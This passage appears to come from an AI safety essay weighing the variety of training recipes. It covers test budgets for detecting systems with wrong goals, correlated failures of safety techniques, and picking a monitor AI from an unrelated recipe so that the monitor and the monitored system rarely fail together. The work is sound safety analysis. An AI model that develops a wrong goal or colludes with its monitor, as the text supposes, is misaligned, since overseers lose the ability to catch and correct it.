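Variety also makes each system harder to predict. A developer with 100 small test runs could use them all on one recipe and, if no outlier appeared, rule out an outlier rate above about 3%. Dividing the runs among five recipes would leave 20 for each, enough to rule out only rates above 14%. A wrong goal found in one recipe might not occur in the others, so each would need its own tests and perhaps its own remedy.

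Whether variety is worth these drawbacks depends on how much it lowers the correlation. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, which is ten times as often as the single technique fails. With the beta distribution used here, all ten would fail together about 0.3% of the time, or about a third as often as the single technique.

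The paper concludes that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often. The same reasoning could apply to choosing an AI system to monitor another. In the running example, two systems from recipe A both go wrong at the same time in 4% of cases. A monitor from an unrelated recipe would lower that risk as long as it went wrong less than 40% of the time, so it could be considerably less reliable than a second system from recipe A and still give more protection.
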